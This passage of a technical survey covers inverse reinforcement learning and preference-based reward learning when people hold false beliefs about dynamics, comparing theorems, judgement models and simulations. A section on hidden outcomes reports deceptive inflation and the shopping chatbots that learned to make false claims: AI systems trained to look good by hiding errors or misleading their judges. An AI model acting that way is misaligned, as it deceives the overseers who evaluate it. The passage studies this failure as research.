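On a slippery floor, pressing "right" earns 1 on average under both reward functions, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Pressing "left" earns −1 and the other two buttons earn 0. A person with either reward function therefore presses "right" most often, and the simplest conclusion is that they want to go right. But under the second reward function, going right is the worst thing a robot could do for them, because each step to the right on the real floor earns them −1.

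### Errors that the Boltzmann model tolerates

A wrong rationality coefficient does no such damage. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner with the Boltzmann model and unlimited data ranks all policies correctly whatever value of $\beta$ it assumes, because a wrong $\beta$ only multiplies the inferred reward function by a positive constant. If the learner only needs to find the optimal policies, the demonstrator doesn't have to fit the Boltzmann model. It is enough that they take every action sometimes and the truly best actions most often. A false belief is therefore harmless for this purpose if it never changes which actions the person takes most often. By contrast, a learner that assumes the demonstrator is optimal is not robust to any misspecification.

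The result for $\beta$ depends on the learner being free to rescale the whole reward function. The learner in the two-route example could not do this, because the goal's value was fixed at 10. Suppose the person's beliefs are correct and their $\beta$ is 1, but the learner assumes 0.5. To explain the same choices, the learner needs a gap of 8 between the routes instead of 4, so it infers a step penalty of 2 instead of 1. A robot using this estimate would not walk six steps to the goal, because it would value the trip at 10 − 12 = −2 when it is really worth 4. The robot would make the trip if the learner could also double the goal's value.

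### A bound on the reward error

Hong and colleagues study a reward function with unknown parameters $\theta$. They compare the person's policy $\pi^*$ with the learner's model $\tilde\pi$ using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi) = \sum_a \pi^*(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\tilde\pi(a \mid s)}.$$

This is zero if the two policies are the same and large if the person often takes actions that the model considers very unlikely.

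Their first result, Theorem 2, is negative. It applies to any task with continuous actions, such as steering, and to any recorded dataset. However small a divergence we allow, there is a person whose policy stays within it in every state and for every $\theta$, whose most likely actions are exactly the recorded ones, and for whom

$$\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 > \tfrac{1}{2} \sup_{\theta, \theta'} \|\theta - \theta'\|^2,$$

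where $\theta^*$ is the true parameter and $\tilde\theta$ the learner's estimate. In other words, the squared error is more than half the largest possible.

The proof constructs this person by starting from the learner's model and picking a true parameter far from the learner's estimate. It then adds a narrow spike of probability around each recorded action, but only for a person with that parameter. The spikes are so narrow that they barely change the policy, yet they make the recorded actions the person's favourites. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in practice, which seems right, because no ordinary false belief about dynamics would put spikes at exactly the recorded actions. The spikes also contain so little probability that this person would almost never produce the dataset.

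Skalse and Abate also conclude, without using spikes, that similar behaviour does not by itself guarantee similar reward functions. If one of two actions has a reward of 0.01 and the other 0, a Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 1$ takes the first 50.25% of the time. If the first action's reward is −0.01 instead, the person's preference is reversed, but their behaviour barely changes: they take that action 49.75% of the time.

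Hong and colleagues' positive result, Theorem 3, needs an extra assumption, strong log-concavity. For every state and action, the logarithm of the action's probability must curve downwards as $\theta$ changes, at a rate of at least some positive constant $c$. With a single parameter, this means that the second derivative is never above $-c$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w^*}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s; \theta^*) \,\|\, \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s; \theta^*)\big)\Big].$$

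The expectation on the left is over datasets, and $w^*$ is the distribution of states the person visits, with later visits discounted. Errors in the model at states the person never reaches therefore don't affect the bound.

With unlimited data, the true parameter's fit under the learner's model falls short of the best possible fit by at most the divergence. If the fit gets worse quickly as $\theta$ moves away from the best estimate, the true parameter cannot be far from that estimate. This argument needs log-concavity only for the learner's model, where a designer can check it, whereas the published theorem assumes it for the person's policy too.

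The bound can be quite close to the actual squared error. If the person in the two-route example believes the chance of slipping is 0.01, the learner's estimate is 0.95 instead of 1, a squared error of 0.0025. The divergence is about 0.0004. If we know $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1, then $c$ is about 0.28, and the theorem limits the squared error to about 0.0028.

Log-concavity is a restrictive condition. It fails in any state where all actions have the same consequences, because the person's choice there does not depend on $\theta$. The proof needs the curvature only on average over the data, so a weaker condition would do. Log-concavity can also fail if an action is attractive for two different reasons. Hong and colleagues give the example of a small grid in which going up is best if $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who often goes up could have a low $\theta$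 or a high one, so a small error in the model could move the estimate from one end of the range to the other.

### From wrong dynamics to a wrong policy

Theorem 3 covers any kind of mistake. Corollary 4 applies it to false beliefs about dynamics by limiting how far they can change the policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim w^*}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big] \le \frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \Delta_P, \qquad \Delta_P = \sup_{s,a} \sum_{s'} \big|P_{\text{believed}}(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\big|.$$

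Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward, and $P$ is the dynamics in the learner's model. $\Delta_P$ is the person's largest error about any action in any state, including states that the person never visits.

In a task with four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and a discount factor of 0.9, the right-hand side is $800\,\Delta_P$, since $(1 - 0.9)^2 = 0.01$. If the true chance of slipping is 0.3 and the person believes it is 0.2, they overestimate the probability of one outcome by 0.1 and underestimate another by 0.1, so $\Delta_P = 0.2$ and the bound is 160. But two actions in such a task can differ in value by at most 20, so the divergence can never exceed about 21, however wrong the person is. The corollary is informative only if $\Delta_P$ is below about 0.026, which means the person misjudges the chance of slipping by less than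 1.3 percentage points.

The bound for the reward function has an extra factor of $2/c$, so with $c = 1$ the squared error is at most $1600\,\Delta_P$. This guarantees an error below 1 only if the person knows the chance of slipping to within about 0.03 percentage points, which is more accurate than anyone's beliefs are.

Part of this looseness is avoidable. An intermediate step in the proof shows that the person misjudges the value of an action by at most $\delta = R_{\max}\Delta_P/(1-\gamma)^2$. The divergence between two Boltzmann policies whose values differ by at most $\delta$ is at most $\delta^2/2$. If the person misjudges the chance of slipping by 0.1 percentage points, then $\delta = 0.2$ and the divergence is at most 0.02, while the corollary gives a bound of 1.6. The sharper bound also explains why the error itself, and not just its square, shrinks in proportion to the false belief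 in the two-route example. But if the person misjudges the chance by 10 percentage points, it gives 200, which is looser than the corollary's bound. Neither bound is very informative for errors of the size that people often make.

### Why the results do not conflict

The most important difference is which reward functions each group allows. Hong and colleagues assume that the true value of $\theta$ is the only one that fits the data best under the person's real policy. This assumption rules out pairs like Anna and Ben. Skalse and Abate allow any reward for any transition, so such pairs always exist. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have more than one best-fitting reward function.

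In the two-route example, the learner knew that a fall had a reward of −10, and the person's belief that the chance of slipping was 0.01 moved its estimate by only 0.05. If the reward for a fall is also unknown, someone who dislikes walking ($\theta = 1$) and gets −10 from a fall behaves exactly like someone who enjoys walking ($\theta = -1$) and gets 790 from a fall. No amount of data on this choice could distinguish them, but almost anyone would rule out the second person in advance. When a false belief is small, such pairs involve either enormous rewards for the misjudged outcome or very little at stake in the other outcomes.

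Making rewards depend only on states and actions, as Hong and colleagues do, is not enough to remove the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate note that the following change then leaves the ranking of policies the same under the dynamics it uses, here the person's:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_{\text{believed}}(s' \mid s,a)\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Under the true dynamics, the added terms no longer cancel. They leave a remainder of $\gamma \sum_{s'} [P_{\text{believed}}(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)]\,\Phi(s')$ for each action, which can change the best policy. The learner in Hong and colleagues' setting avoids this problem because it has a small set of parameters that the data can determine.

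The two groups also measure error differently. Skalse and Abate criticise the squared distance between parameters because it can be small for opposite goals and large for equivalent ones. In the two-route example, a robot hurries under a step penalty of 0.1 and dawdles under one of −0.1, although the two values are close. It takes the short route under penalties of both 1 and 3, which are much further apart. The squared distance is still useful if the robot may later act somewhere new, where a small error in the parameters could matter.

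STARC has the opposite drawback, because it ignores how much reward is at stake. Suppose that all rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that the person believes the chance of a fall is $p$ when it is really zero. They then misjudge the value of a single crossing by at most $2p$. If $p = 0.01$, Anna's rewards could be about 0.01 for a safe crossing and −1 for a fall. The learner would again infer that crossing is worth nothing, and the distance would still be 0.5, but Anna would lose only about 0.01 if the robot stayed put. The distance is large because it is relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, which is also about 0.01 here. So the theorem shows that a slight false belief may make the learner lose a large share of the possible gain, but not that the loss is large in absolute terms.

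A single counterexample violates Skalse and Abate's definition, even if the learner does well for most reward functions. They suggest restricting the set of reward functions to likely ones, but warn that the set must include the true one. Hong and colleagues' theorem also depends on an assumption, log-concavity, and they acknowledge that someone who relies on the theorem when that assumption fails could get a very bad estimate without knowing it. In their tests with simulated and real demonstrators, the reward error shrank as the model of the person improved.

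Hong and colleagues' optimism seems justified when the designer already knows most of the reward function and needs demonstrations to estimate a few numbers. When the reward function is mostly unknown, Skalse and Abate's pessimism is more appropriate, because more accurate models of people would not be enough to determine it. The learner would need other evidence, such as comparisons or demonstrations in several environments. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites Cao and colleagues (2021), who showed that combining demonstrations from different environments reduces the ambiguity, at least for demonstrators whose model of the dynamics is correct.

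### Later work

More recent papers have mostly worked around the disagreement. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites both groups as evidence that reward inference can be "highly brittle", although Hong and colleagues mainly argued that it usually is not. The paper proposes collecting behaviour on tasks whose rewards are already known and training a model to map behaviour directly to rewards. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the machine-learning literature with a parallel one in economics. They still describe it as a basic challenge for both fields that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

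The closest extension is *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose method is meant to learn reward functions that carry over to new dynamics. An appendix allows for imperfect demonstrators, as long as a single reward function close to the true one explains their behaviour under all the dynamics considered. This covers someone who is slightly mistaken about the goal, and someone whose $\beta$ differs modestly from the learner's.

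False beliefs about dynamics generally don't meet this condition. If the person in the two-route example believes that the chance of slipping is 0.1, their behaviour fits a step penalty of 0.5. If the long route took ten steps instead of six, the same belief would fit a penalty of 0.75, so no single penalty fits both cases. This may offer a way to detect a false belief, since a learner that infers a different reward in each environment may have the wrong model of the person.

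### The missing theorem for comparisons

Neither group proves a corresponding result for comparisons. No such result is needed if people judge recordings by return alone, because their beliefs about the dynamics do not affect the calculation. But people who look ahead or judge the quality of decisions do use those beliefs, so a bound on the resulting error would be useful.

Part of the answer seems to follow from the earlier of Skalse and Abate's papers, whose framework covers anything that can be computed from a reward function, not only policies. Under advantage-based judgement, a person's answers depend on the reward function only through the advantages of the actions, and redistribution leaves these unchanged. The negative result should then apply, and Anna and Ben, who both expect nothing from crossing, would give the same answers about it. Bootstrapped-return judgement also counts the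 rewards that appear in the clip, so Anna would still score a recorded safe crossing at 3 and Ben at −3. Their false belief could distort only their estimates of what comes after the clip. A positive result like Theorem 3 would need a limit on how far such estimates can shift a person's answers, and neither group provides one.

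## When comparisons also depend on beliefs about dynamics

Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Only the second clip includes a penalty, for the scrape, so a person who judges the clips by return prefers the first. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the second, because they can tell what will happen next. Their predictions of how each car will move depend on their believed dynamics.

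### Three ways to judge a clip

Suppose a clip passes through the states $s_0, \dots, s_T$ and the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Each of the three main models of judgement gives the clip a score, which is its value in the Boltzmann formula. Without discounting, the scores are as follows.

| Judgement | Score of the clip | Where the believed dynamics enter |
|---|---|---|
| Return-based | $\sum_{t<T} r(s_t,a_t)$ | Nowhere |
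| Advantage-based | $\sum_{t<T} \big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big]$ | At every step |
| Bootstrapped-return | $V(s_T)$ plus the return-based score | Only in the value of the last state |

Here $Q$ and $V$ are the values that the person assigns using the believed dynamics. The advantage of an action, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is zero for the best action in a state and negative for every other action. Knox and colleagues proposed advantage-based judgement, and *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* developed bootstrapped-return judgement, in which $V$ can be any estimate of what will follow, even a wrong one.

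The advantage-based and bootstrapped-return scores are closely related. Writing out $Q$ and adding up the steps gives

$$\sum_t \big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big] = \sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T) - V(s_0) - \sum_t \text{luck}_t,$$

$$\text{luck}_t = V(s_{t+1}) - \sum_{s'} P_{\text{believed}}(s' \mid s_t,a_t)\, V(s').$$

An advantage-based judge therefore takes the bootstrapped return and subtracts both the value of the starting state and whatever they attribute to luck. If two clips start in the same state, the starting values cancel, so only the luck term can make this judge's comparison differ from one based on the bootstrapped return alone.

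### Judging the two routes

In the two-route example, the person values the short route at 2 and the long one at 4, because they wrongly believe the ledge has a 0.3 chance of causing a fall. The true step penalty $\theta$ is 1.

Suppose an advantage-based judge watches recordings of both finished routes. The short route has a return of 8. The judge subtracts 4 for the value of the starting position and 6 for luck, because the crossing led to a reward of 10 when they expected 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. The short route therefore scores −2, and the long route scores 4 − 4 = 0. The judge prefers the long route with log-odds of 2, or a probability of 88%. A demonstrator with the same belief would take the long route with the same probability.

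A learner that assumes the true dynamics predicts that the long route will score $4\theta$ less than the short one, so it infers $\theta = -0.5$, the same error it makes with demonstrations. Switching the learner to the return-based model would not help, because the true dynamics involve no luck and the two models therefore predict the same answers.

The other two judges get the finished routes right, but cutting the clips after one step changes their answers too.

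| Judge | Finished routes | Clips of the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Return-based | Short route, log-odds 4 | Indifferent |
| Advantage-based | Long route, log-odds 2 | Long route, log-odds 2 |
| Bootstrapped-return | Short route, log-odds 4 | Long route, log-odds 2 |

After one step, both clips have a return of −1, so a return-based judge has no reason to prefer either. A bootstrapped-return judge adds the return they expect from the rest of the route. This is 3 on the short route (4 for the ledge minus 1 for the remaining step) and 5 on the long route (10 minus 5). Including the first step, the totals are 2 and 4, as they would be for a demonstrator.

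The learner's conclusion from the one-step clips depends on how it models the judge. A return-based learner predicts a 50% chance of either answer for every value of $\theta$, so it cannot explain the preference. A learner that models the judge as looking ahead, but computes $V$ from the true dynamics, again infers $\theta = -0.5$. If the learner instead treats $V$ as unknown, it concludes only that the judge expects 2 more points to follow the first step of the long route than the first step of the short one. This conclusion describes the judge's belief correctly but does not determine $\theta$.

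Other questions can then determine $\theta$. Suppose the walker can also pause, with the same penalty as for a step. One clip shows a single step along the long route, and another shows a pause followed by the same step. Both clips end in the same place, so $V$ cancels and the scores differ by $\theta$. The judge prefers the clip without the pause 73% of the time, which gives $\theta = 1$ whatever they believe about the ledge.

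### Separating goals from false beliefs

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* proves that this kind of separation is possible in general under two assumptions. The first is that some reward function represents the person's preferences between complete futures, meaning probability distributions over infinitely long trajectories. The second is that, for some imagined policy and dynamics, the person prefers clip A to clip B exactly when they would prefer the future that starts with A and continues as imagined to the one that starts with B.

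By the alignment theorem, these assumptions imply that some pair of functions $(r, V)$ reproduces all the person's preferences between clips, and that in every such pair, $r$ ranks complete futures as the person does. The learner can therefore fit $r$ and $V$ together, keep $r$, and discard $V$, which contains the false beliefs.

The theorem works because $V$ depends only on where a clip ends. Suppose a robot can go round either of two loops. The gap in total reward between the loops grows with every lap, while the contribution of $V$ stays the same. A learner with the wrong reward function would predict the wrong answer once the clips were long enough, and no choice of $V$ could correct it. If people choose according to the Boltzmann formula, short clips can be enough, because the frequency of each answer shows how large the gap is.

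The future the person imagines can be inaccurate, but they must imagine the same policy and dynamics after every clip. They must also believe that a clip's influence eventually fades. The theorem therefore does not cover someone who thinks the robot could end a clip in either of two rooms and be stuck there forever. It also assumes that the person judges what they saw correctly and is wrong only about what comes next.

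The paper tests the method on a five-by-five grid with two simulated people who both want a robot to reach the top right corner. One knows that the walls are solid, while the other believes that the robot can pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side of the grid, which would put every corner close to the goal. The two often gave different answers about the same clips, but the learner recovered the same reward function from both. Even on this small grid, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

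The researchers had made the problem harder by leaving out pairs of clips that ended in the same square. Learning was faster with such pairs, especially when the simulated person's estimates of the future varied a lot between squares. The simulated people chose exactly as the learner assumed, so the experiment shows that the method can work when its model is right.

The paper also analyses what happens when the learner assumes the wrong kind of judgement. The table shows whether the learner recovers the person's goals, given unlimited comparisons and the true dynamics.

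| How the person judges | Return-based learner | Advantage-based learner | Bootstrapped-return learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return-based | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Advantage-based | Only if the person's beliefs are correct | Only if the person's beliefs are correct | Only if the person's beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped-return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

The bootstrapped-return learner handles a return-based judge because it can set $V$ to zero everywhere. Its model seems the safest of the three when the learner doesn't know how people judge, though it needs more data because it has more to estimate.

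No learner in the table works for an advantage-based judge who has false beliefs. Such a judge uses the believed dynamics at every step, so the learner can't account for the error with a separate term. With unlimited data, the learner recovers the advantages that the person believes in. The actions with an advantage of zero are the best ones according to the person's beliefs, so a robot that acts on these advantages carries out the person's mistaken plan. Comparisons from this judge therefore have the same systematic error as demonstrations.

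In the paper's example, a robot should reach a treasure on the right of a grid. A person who wrongly believes that the grid wraps around prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. An advantage-based learner that correctly models the grid's edges can fit this preference only by assigning a large reward to the left. A bootstrapped-return learner can fit it with a high $V$ at the left edge and no reward there.

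If the person's beliefs are correct, comparing by advantage does little harm, even when the learner assumes the person compares by return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* shows that such a learner treats the advantages as rewards. The best action in each state then has a reward of 0 and all others have a negative reward, so the best policies stay the same. But estimates are never exact, and if errors make the rewards around a loop add up to more than zero, the robot may go round the loop for ever instead of finishing the task.

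### Mistaking look-ahead for reward

A return-based learner can infer a badly wrong reward function from a judge who looks ahead, even if the judge's beliefs are correct. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study questions that compare two single moves from the same state. If the questions link all the states together, a return-based learner with unlimited data infers a reward function equal to $V$ plus a constant, which measures how promising each state is instead of how good it is to be there.

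Their main example has three states, which could describe someone who enjoys concerts but dislikes queuing. Being at home has a reward of 0, queuing −1, and the concert 20. At each step at home, the person has a 1% chance of being able to join a queue. The queue leads straight to the concert, and the concert leads back home. The best policy is to go to every concert, which gives an average reward of about 0.19 per step.

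Under correct beliefs, being in the queue is worth 18.6 more than being at home, and being at the concert is worth 19.8 more. A robot that mistakes these values for rewards could go to concerts and collect about 0.4 per step on average, or stay in the queue and collect 18.6 at every step. It therefore stays in the queue for ever, where the true reward is −1 per step, the worst average any policy can achieve here.

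Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any concert reward above about 1.01 if the chance of joining a queue is 1%. Longer clips produce a mixture of $r$ and $V$ instead of $V$ alone, but even a little $V$ in the mixture leads to the worst policy if the final reward is large enough and opportunities are rare enough. The researchers expect similar failures wherever the robot can visit the best states only rarely but can stay in an unpleasant, promising state indefinitely.

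Advantages avoid this problem because they subtract the value of the state that the agent is leaving. Staying in the queue has a negative advantage, whereas a robot that treats $V$ as a reward collects the full value of the queue at every step. If people's beliefs are false, the robot may even stay in a state that leads to no reward, such as the left edge of the grid with the treasure.

One remedy is to show longer clips, so that people have less to predict. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, model a judge whose estimate of what follows a clip can be wrong by up to $\nu$. Their method trains a policy directly from comparisons, without a separate reward function. With probability at least $1-q$, the error in the estimated value of the policy is at most

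$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L \log(2/q)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu,$$

where $L$ is the length of each clip and $N$ is the total number of steps that the judge watches. The second term is the judge's error, which discounting reduces as the clips get longer. At $\gamma = 0.9$, about 39% of it remains with clips of 10 steps and 14% with clips of 20. But longer clips also mean fewer clips for the same viewing time, which increases the first term.

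In tests on a simulated running robot, the best clip length increased with the number of steps the judge could watch, as the bound predicts. But these tests did not involve false beliefs, because the simulated judge's estimate of future reward was the reward the robot later collected.

In the two-route example, which has no discounting, what a clip shows matters more than its length. A judge who uses the bootstrapped return makes the full error if the clip stops before the ledge, and no error if it shows the crossing and the arrival.

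### Beliefs about the agent's competence

What follows a clip depends on the agent as well as the environment. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and worse for one that makes mistakes. They propose a belief-based model, in which a person judges actions by what would follow if the agent behaved as the person expects it to after training. If that expected policy is $\pi_{\text{belief}}$, the probability of preferring trajectory $\xi_A$ to $\xi_B$ is

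$$P(\xi_A) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \sum_{\xi_A} \gamma^t A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t,a_t)\big)}{\exp\big(\beta \sum_{\xi_A} \gamma^t A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t,a_t)\big) + \exp\big(\beta \sum_{\xi_B} \gamma^t A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t,a_t)\big)},$$

where $A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}$ is the advantage of an action under that policy. Advantage-based judgement is the special case in which the person expects the agent to behave optimally.

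In the two-route example, a 0.3 chance of slipping could come from a slippery ledge or a clumsy robot. The judge does the same calculation in both cases and prefers the long route. But if the trained robot really will slip 30% of the time, the long route is the right choice, and a judge who assumed perfect footing would wrongly prefer the ledge.

A correct belief about competence is also harder to form than one about the ledge, because it concerns a robot that does not exist yet. Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as one that leads a person to give answers resulting in the best policy that training could produce from the given pairs of clips.

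They then bound the cost of departing from this ideal. Suppose the person misjudges the value of one action in one state by $\delta$. The return $J$ of the trained policy then satisfies

$$J \ge J^* - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $J^*$ is the return of the policy that the ideal belief would have produced. The mistake matters only if it makes the wrong action look best. In that case, the wrong action can be at most $\delta$ worse than the right one, and the agent loses at most that much each time it visits the state. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ covers an agent that is always in that state. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound allows a loss of $10\delta$, but if the agent spends only 5% of its discounted time in the state, a sharper version in the appendix reduces this to $0.5\delta$.

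The theorem assumes that each clip shows a single step, that the person makes no random mistakes, and that the trained policy is consistent with every answer. It also assumes that the policy's action in each state can be set independently of its actions in other states, which is not true of neural networks. The last step of the proof also assumes that the ideal belief gives the correct action values for the trained agent.

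This bound partly fills the gap left by the theorems on demonstrations. Its proof depends on the size of the error in an action's value, not its source, so it also seems to apply to false beliefs about dynamics. In the two-route example, the advantage-based judge values the short route at 2 instead of 8, an error of 6. The robot makes this choice once per trip, so it should lose at most 6, and it loses 4. But the bound covers only performance on the original task, not how accurate an inferred reward function would be elsewhere.

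Dandekar and colleagues also ran a synthetic experiment on a seven-by-seven grid, with two cliff squares on the straight line between the start and the goal. The agent made a random move with some fixed probability, and a simulated judge could be wrong about that probability. The table shows the average return after training on the judge's preferences.

| Random moves the judge expects | No random moves | 10% random moves | 30% random moves | 50% random moves |
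|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

For an agent that makes no random moves, the return fell from 7.92 to 3.49 when the judge expected 10% of its moves to be random. The correct belief gave the best result for three of the four agents, though for the agent that moved randomly 30% of the time, its lead over a belief that no moves were random was within the margin of error.

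The exception is the agent with 10% random moves, which did better with a judge who expected none (3.11) than with one who was right (1.47). Returns also did not fall steadily as beliefs got worse. For the agent without random moves, a judge who expected 50% was about as good as one who expected 10%, and better than one who expected 30%. For the agents with 30% and 50% random moves, returns were lowest with the judge who expected 10%, even though the judge who expected none was further from the truth. The experiment supports the claim that wrong beliefs about competence can lower returns, but the size of the mistake does not reliably predict by how much.

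### Outcomes the judge does not see

False beliefs can also distort comparisons of finished trajectories if part of what happened is hidden. Lang and colleagues assume that a person who sees observations $o$ forms a belief $B(\xi \mid o)$ about the trajectory behind them. The person then prefers $o_A$ to $o_B$ with probability

$$\sigma\Big(\beta\big(\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim B(\cdot \mid o_A)}[G(\xi)] - \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim B(\cdot \mid o_B)}[G(\xi)]\big)\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

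The believed dynamics can enter through $B$, for example if the camera loses sight of the walker at the ledge.

A learner that assumes people see everything trains a policy to look good, and Lang and colleagues prove that this leads to two kinds of failure. How good a policy looks equals how good it is, plus the average amount by which people overrate it, minus the average amount by which they underrate it. If the trained policy is worse than the best policy but looks better, people must overrate it more than the best policy or underrate it less.

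Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, and the assistant that hides its error messages is an example. They call the second overjustification. For example, if a successful installation produces no message and the person suspects that the assistant skipped the job, the assistant learns to print long logs that the person would rather not read. The problem would disappear if the person knew the agent's policy and the true dynamics and reasoned perfectly from them, because the person's errors would then cancel out on average.

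If the learner knows what the person believes, it can sometimes correct for errors in that belief. When the walker is hidden from the ledge onwards, the person prefers the long route with log-odds of 2. A learner that knows the person believes the chance of slipping is 0.3 calculates that the short route looks worth $4 - 2\theta$ to the person and the long one $10 - 6\theta$. It sets the difference, $6 - 4\theta$, equal to 2 and gets $\theta = 1$, which is correct. If the learner thinks the person believes the chance is 0.25, it infers $\theta = 0.75$. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors about the person's belief cause only small errors in the inferred returns, provided that the answers would determine the returns if the belief were known exactly.

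That condition often fails. If the learner doesn't know the reward for a fall either, the same answers also fit someone who enjoys walking ($\theta = -0.5$) and likes falling as much as reaching the goal. Lang and colleagues tested a learner that knew the simulated person's beliefs in four settings based on software installation. It found the best policy in three of them, while the ordinary learner found it in none. In one of the three, the answers did not determine the returns, and the researchers attributed the success to luck.

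The agent's behaviour may also change the person's belief, as with the shopping chatbots that learned to make false claims. Liang and colleagues point out that simulated outcomes remove the incentive to mislead even if the simulation is inaccurate, because the simulation's errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the person.

People can also miss things in plain view. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) models the log-odds of an answer as $\eta + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in value that the person would find after careful thought, $\beta$ depends on how much attention they give to that pair, and $\eta$ is a default tendency towards one answer. Someone who does not notice how a crossing went may answer according to how they expected it to go, so their answer would again depend on their believed dynamics, through $\eta$.

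Uneven attention can change the learned ranking even when the person has no default tendency. In one of Xing's examples, A is better than B and B is better than C. The person prefers A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, because the difference between B and C is easier to notice. The person usually picks the better option in each pair. But if each pair comes up equally often, B wins 64% of its comparisons and A only 60%, so a standard learner ranks B first. More answers to the same questions would not correct this. Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot separate reward from attention and default tendencies without further assumptions.

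Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that cannot see the states in each trajectory directly and has to reconstruct them from noisy observations, using its own estimate of the dynamics. Part of their bound on the reward error shrinks as people answer more questions, but more answers do not remove the part that comes from the learner's mistakes about the dynamics. The bound requires the influence of past states to fade quickly, so that errors in the reconstruction do not build up. The two-route example does not meet this requirement, because each move in it has only one possible result.

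## Simulations of demonstrators with wrong beliefs

In the two-route example, a false belief about one ledge reversed the sign of the learner's estimate, but there were only two routes and one unknown number. Simulations can test whether the error is as serious in larger tasks. Researchers choose the simulated person's reward function and beliefs, so they can check the learner's estimate against the true reward function. With real people, they would first have to infer that reward function. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that a wrong assumption about people's biases would make this inference wrong too.

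### Optimism and short-sightedness

Ghosal and colleagues used a ten-by-ten grid with tiles in four colours and a goal in the bottom right corner. The reward for landing on a tile depended on its colour, so the reward function consisted of four numbers. The learner started with 1,000 possible reward functions and updated their probabilities after five demonstrations. Moves had a small random element, set at 0.1.

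The simulated demonstrators made Boltzmann-rational choices with $\beta = 1$, but based them on distorted values. Optimists and pessimists planned with the dynamics

$$P_{\text{believed}}(s' \mid s,a) \propto P(s' \mid s,a)\, \exp\big(\tau\,[r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')]\big),$$

where $V$ is the value that the person assigns to the next state. A positive $\tau$ makes good outcomes seem more likely than they are, and a negative $\tau$ makes bad outcomes seem more likely. Suppose that a ledge has a true 10% chance of causing a fall, and that a safe crossing is worth 10 and a fall −10. With $\tau = 0.1$ the person believes the chance of a fall is 1.5%, and with $\tau = -0.1$ they believe it is 45%.

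The formula can't represent every false belief about dynamics. An impossible outcome stays impossible whatever $\tau$ is, so a pessimist of this kind would never fear the safe tiles in the commuter's courtyard.

Short-sighted demonstrators knew the true dynamics but discounted later rewards too heavily. Ghosal and colleagues compared three learners on each type of demonstrator:

- The default learner assumed that $\beta$ was 1.
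- The fitted learner first estimated $\beta$ from the same person's demonstrations for four known reward functions, with five demonstrations for each.
- The oracle knew the person's bias exactly.

Regret is scaled so that 0 means the robot performs as well as possible and 1 means it does no better than a robot that moves at random.

Fitting $\beta$ lowered regret for short-sighted demonstrators but made little difference for optimists or pessimists. For optimists and pessimists, regret rose as $\tau$ moved away from zero. The oracle often did much better than the fitted learner, so the demonstrations contained information that the Boltzmann model could not extract.

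Fitting $\beta$ can greatly reduce regret when the bias does not concern the dynamics. One simulated demonstrator was short-sighted and gave too much weight to the single largest reward along the way. For this demonstrator, regret was 0.37 for the default learner, 0.11 for the fitted learner and 0.05 for the oracle.

### Why fitting beta does not correct a false belief

Changing $\beta$ scales the gaps between the values of actions, and short-sightedness often has a similar effect. Suppose one action leaves a person five steps from a goal worth 10 and another leaves them seven steps away. With a discount factor of 0.9, the actions are worth 5.9 and 4.8, and the person takes the better one 75% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.5, they are worth 0.31 and 0.08, and that falls to 56%. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 can reproduce this behaviour by setting $\beta$ to about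 0.2. The match is only approximate across the whole task because the best-fitting $\beta$ depends on the distance to the goal.

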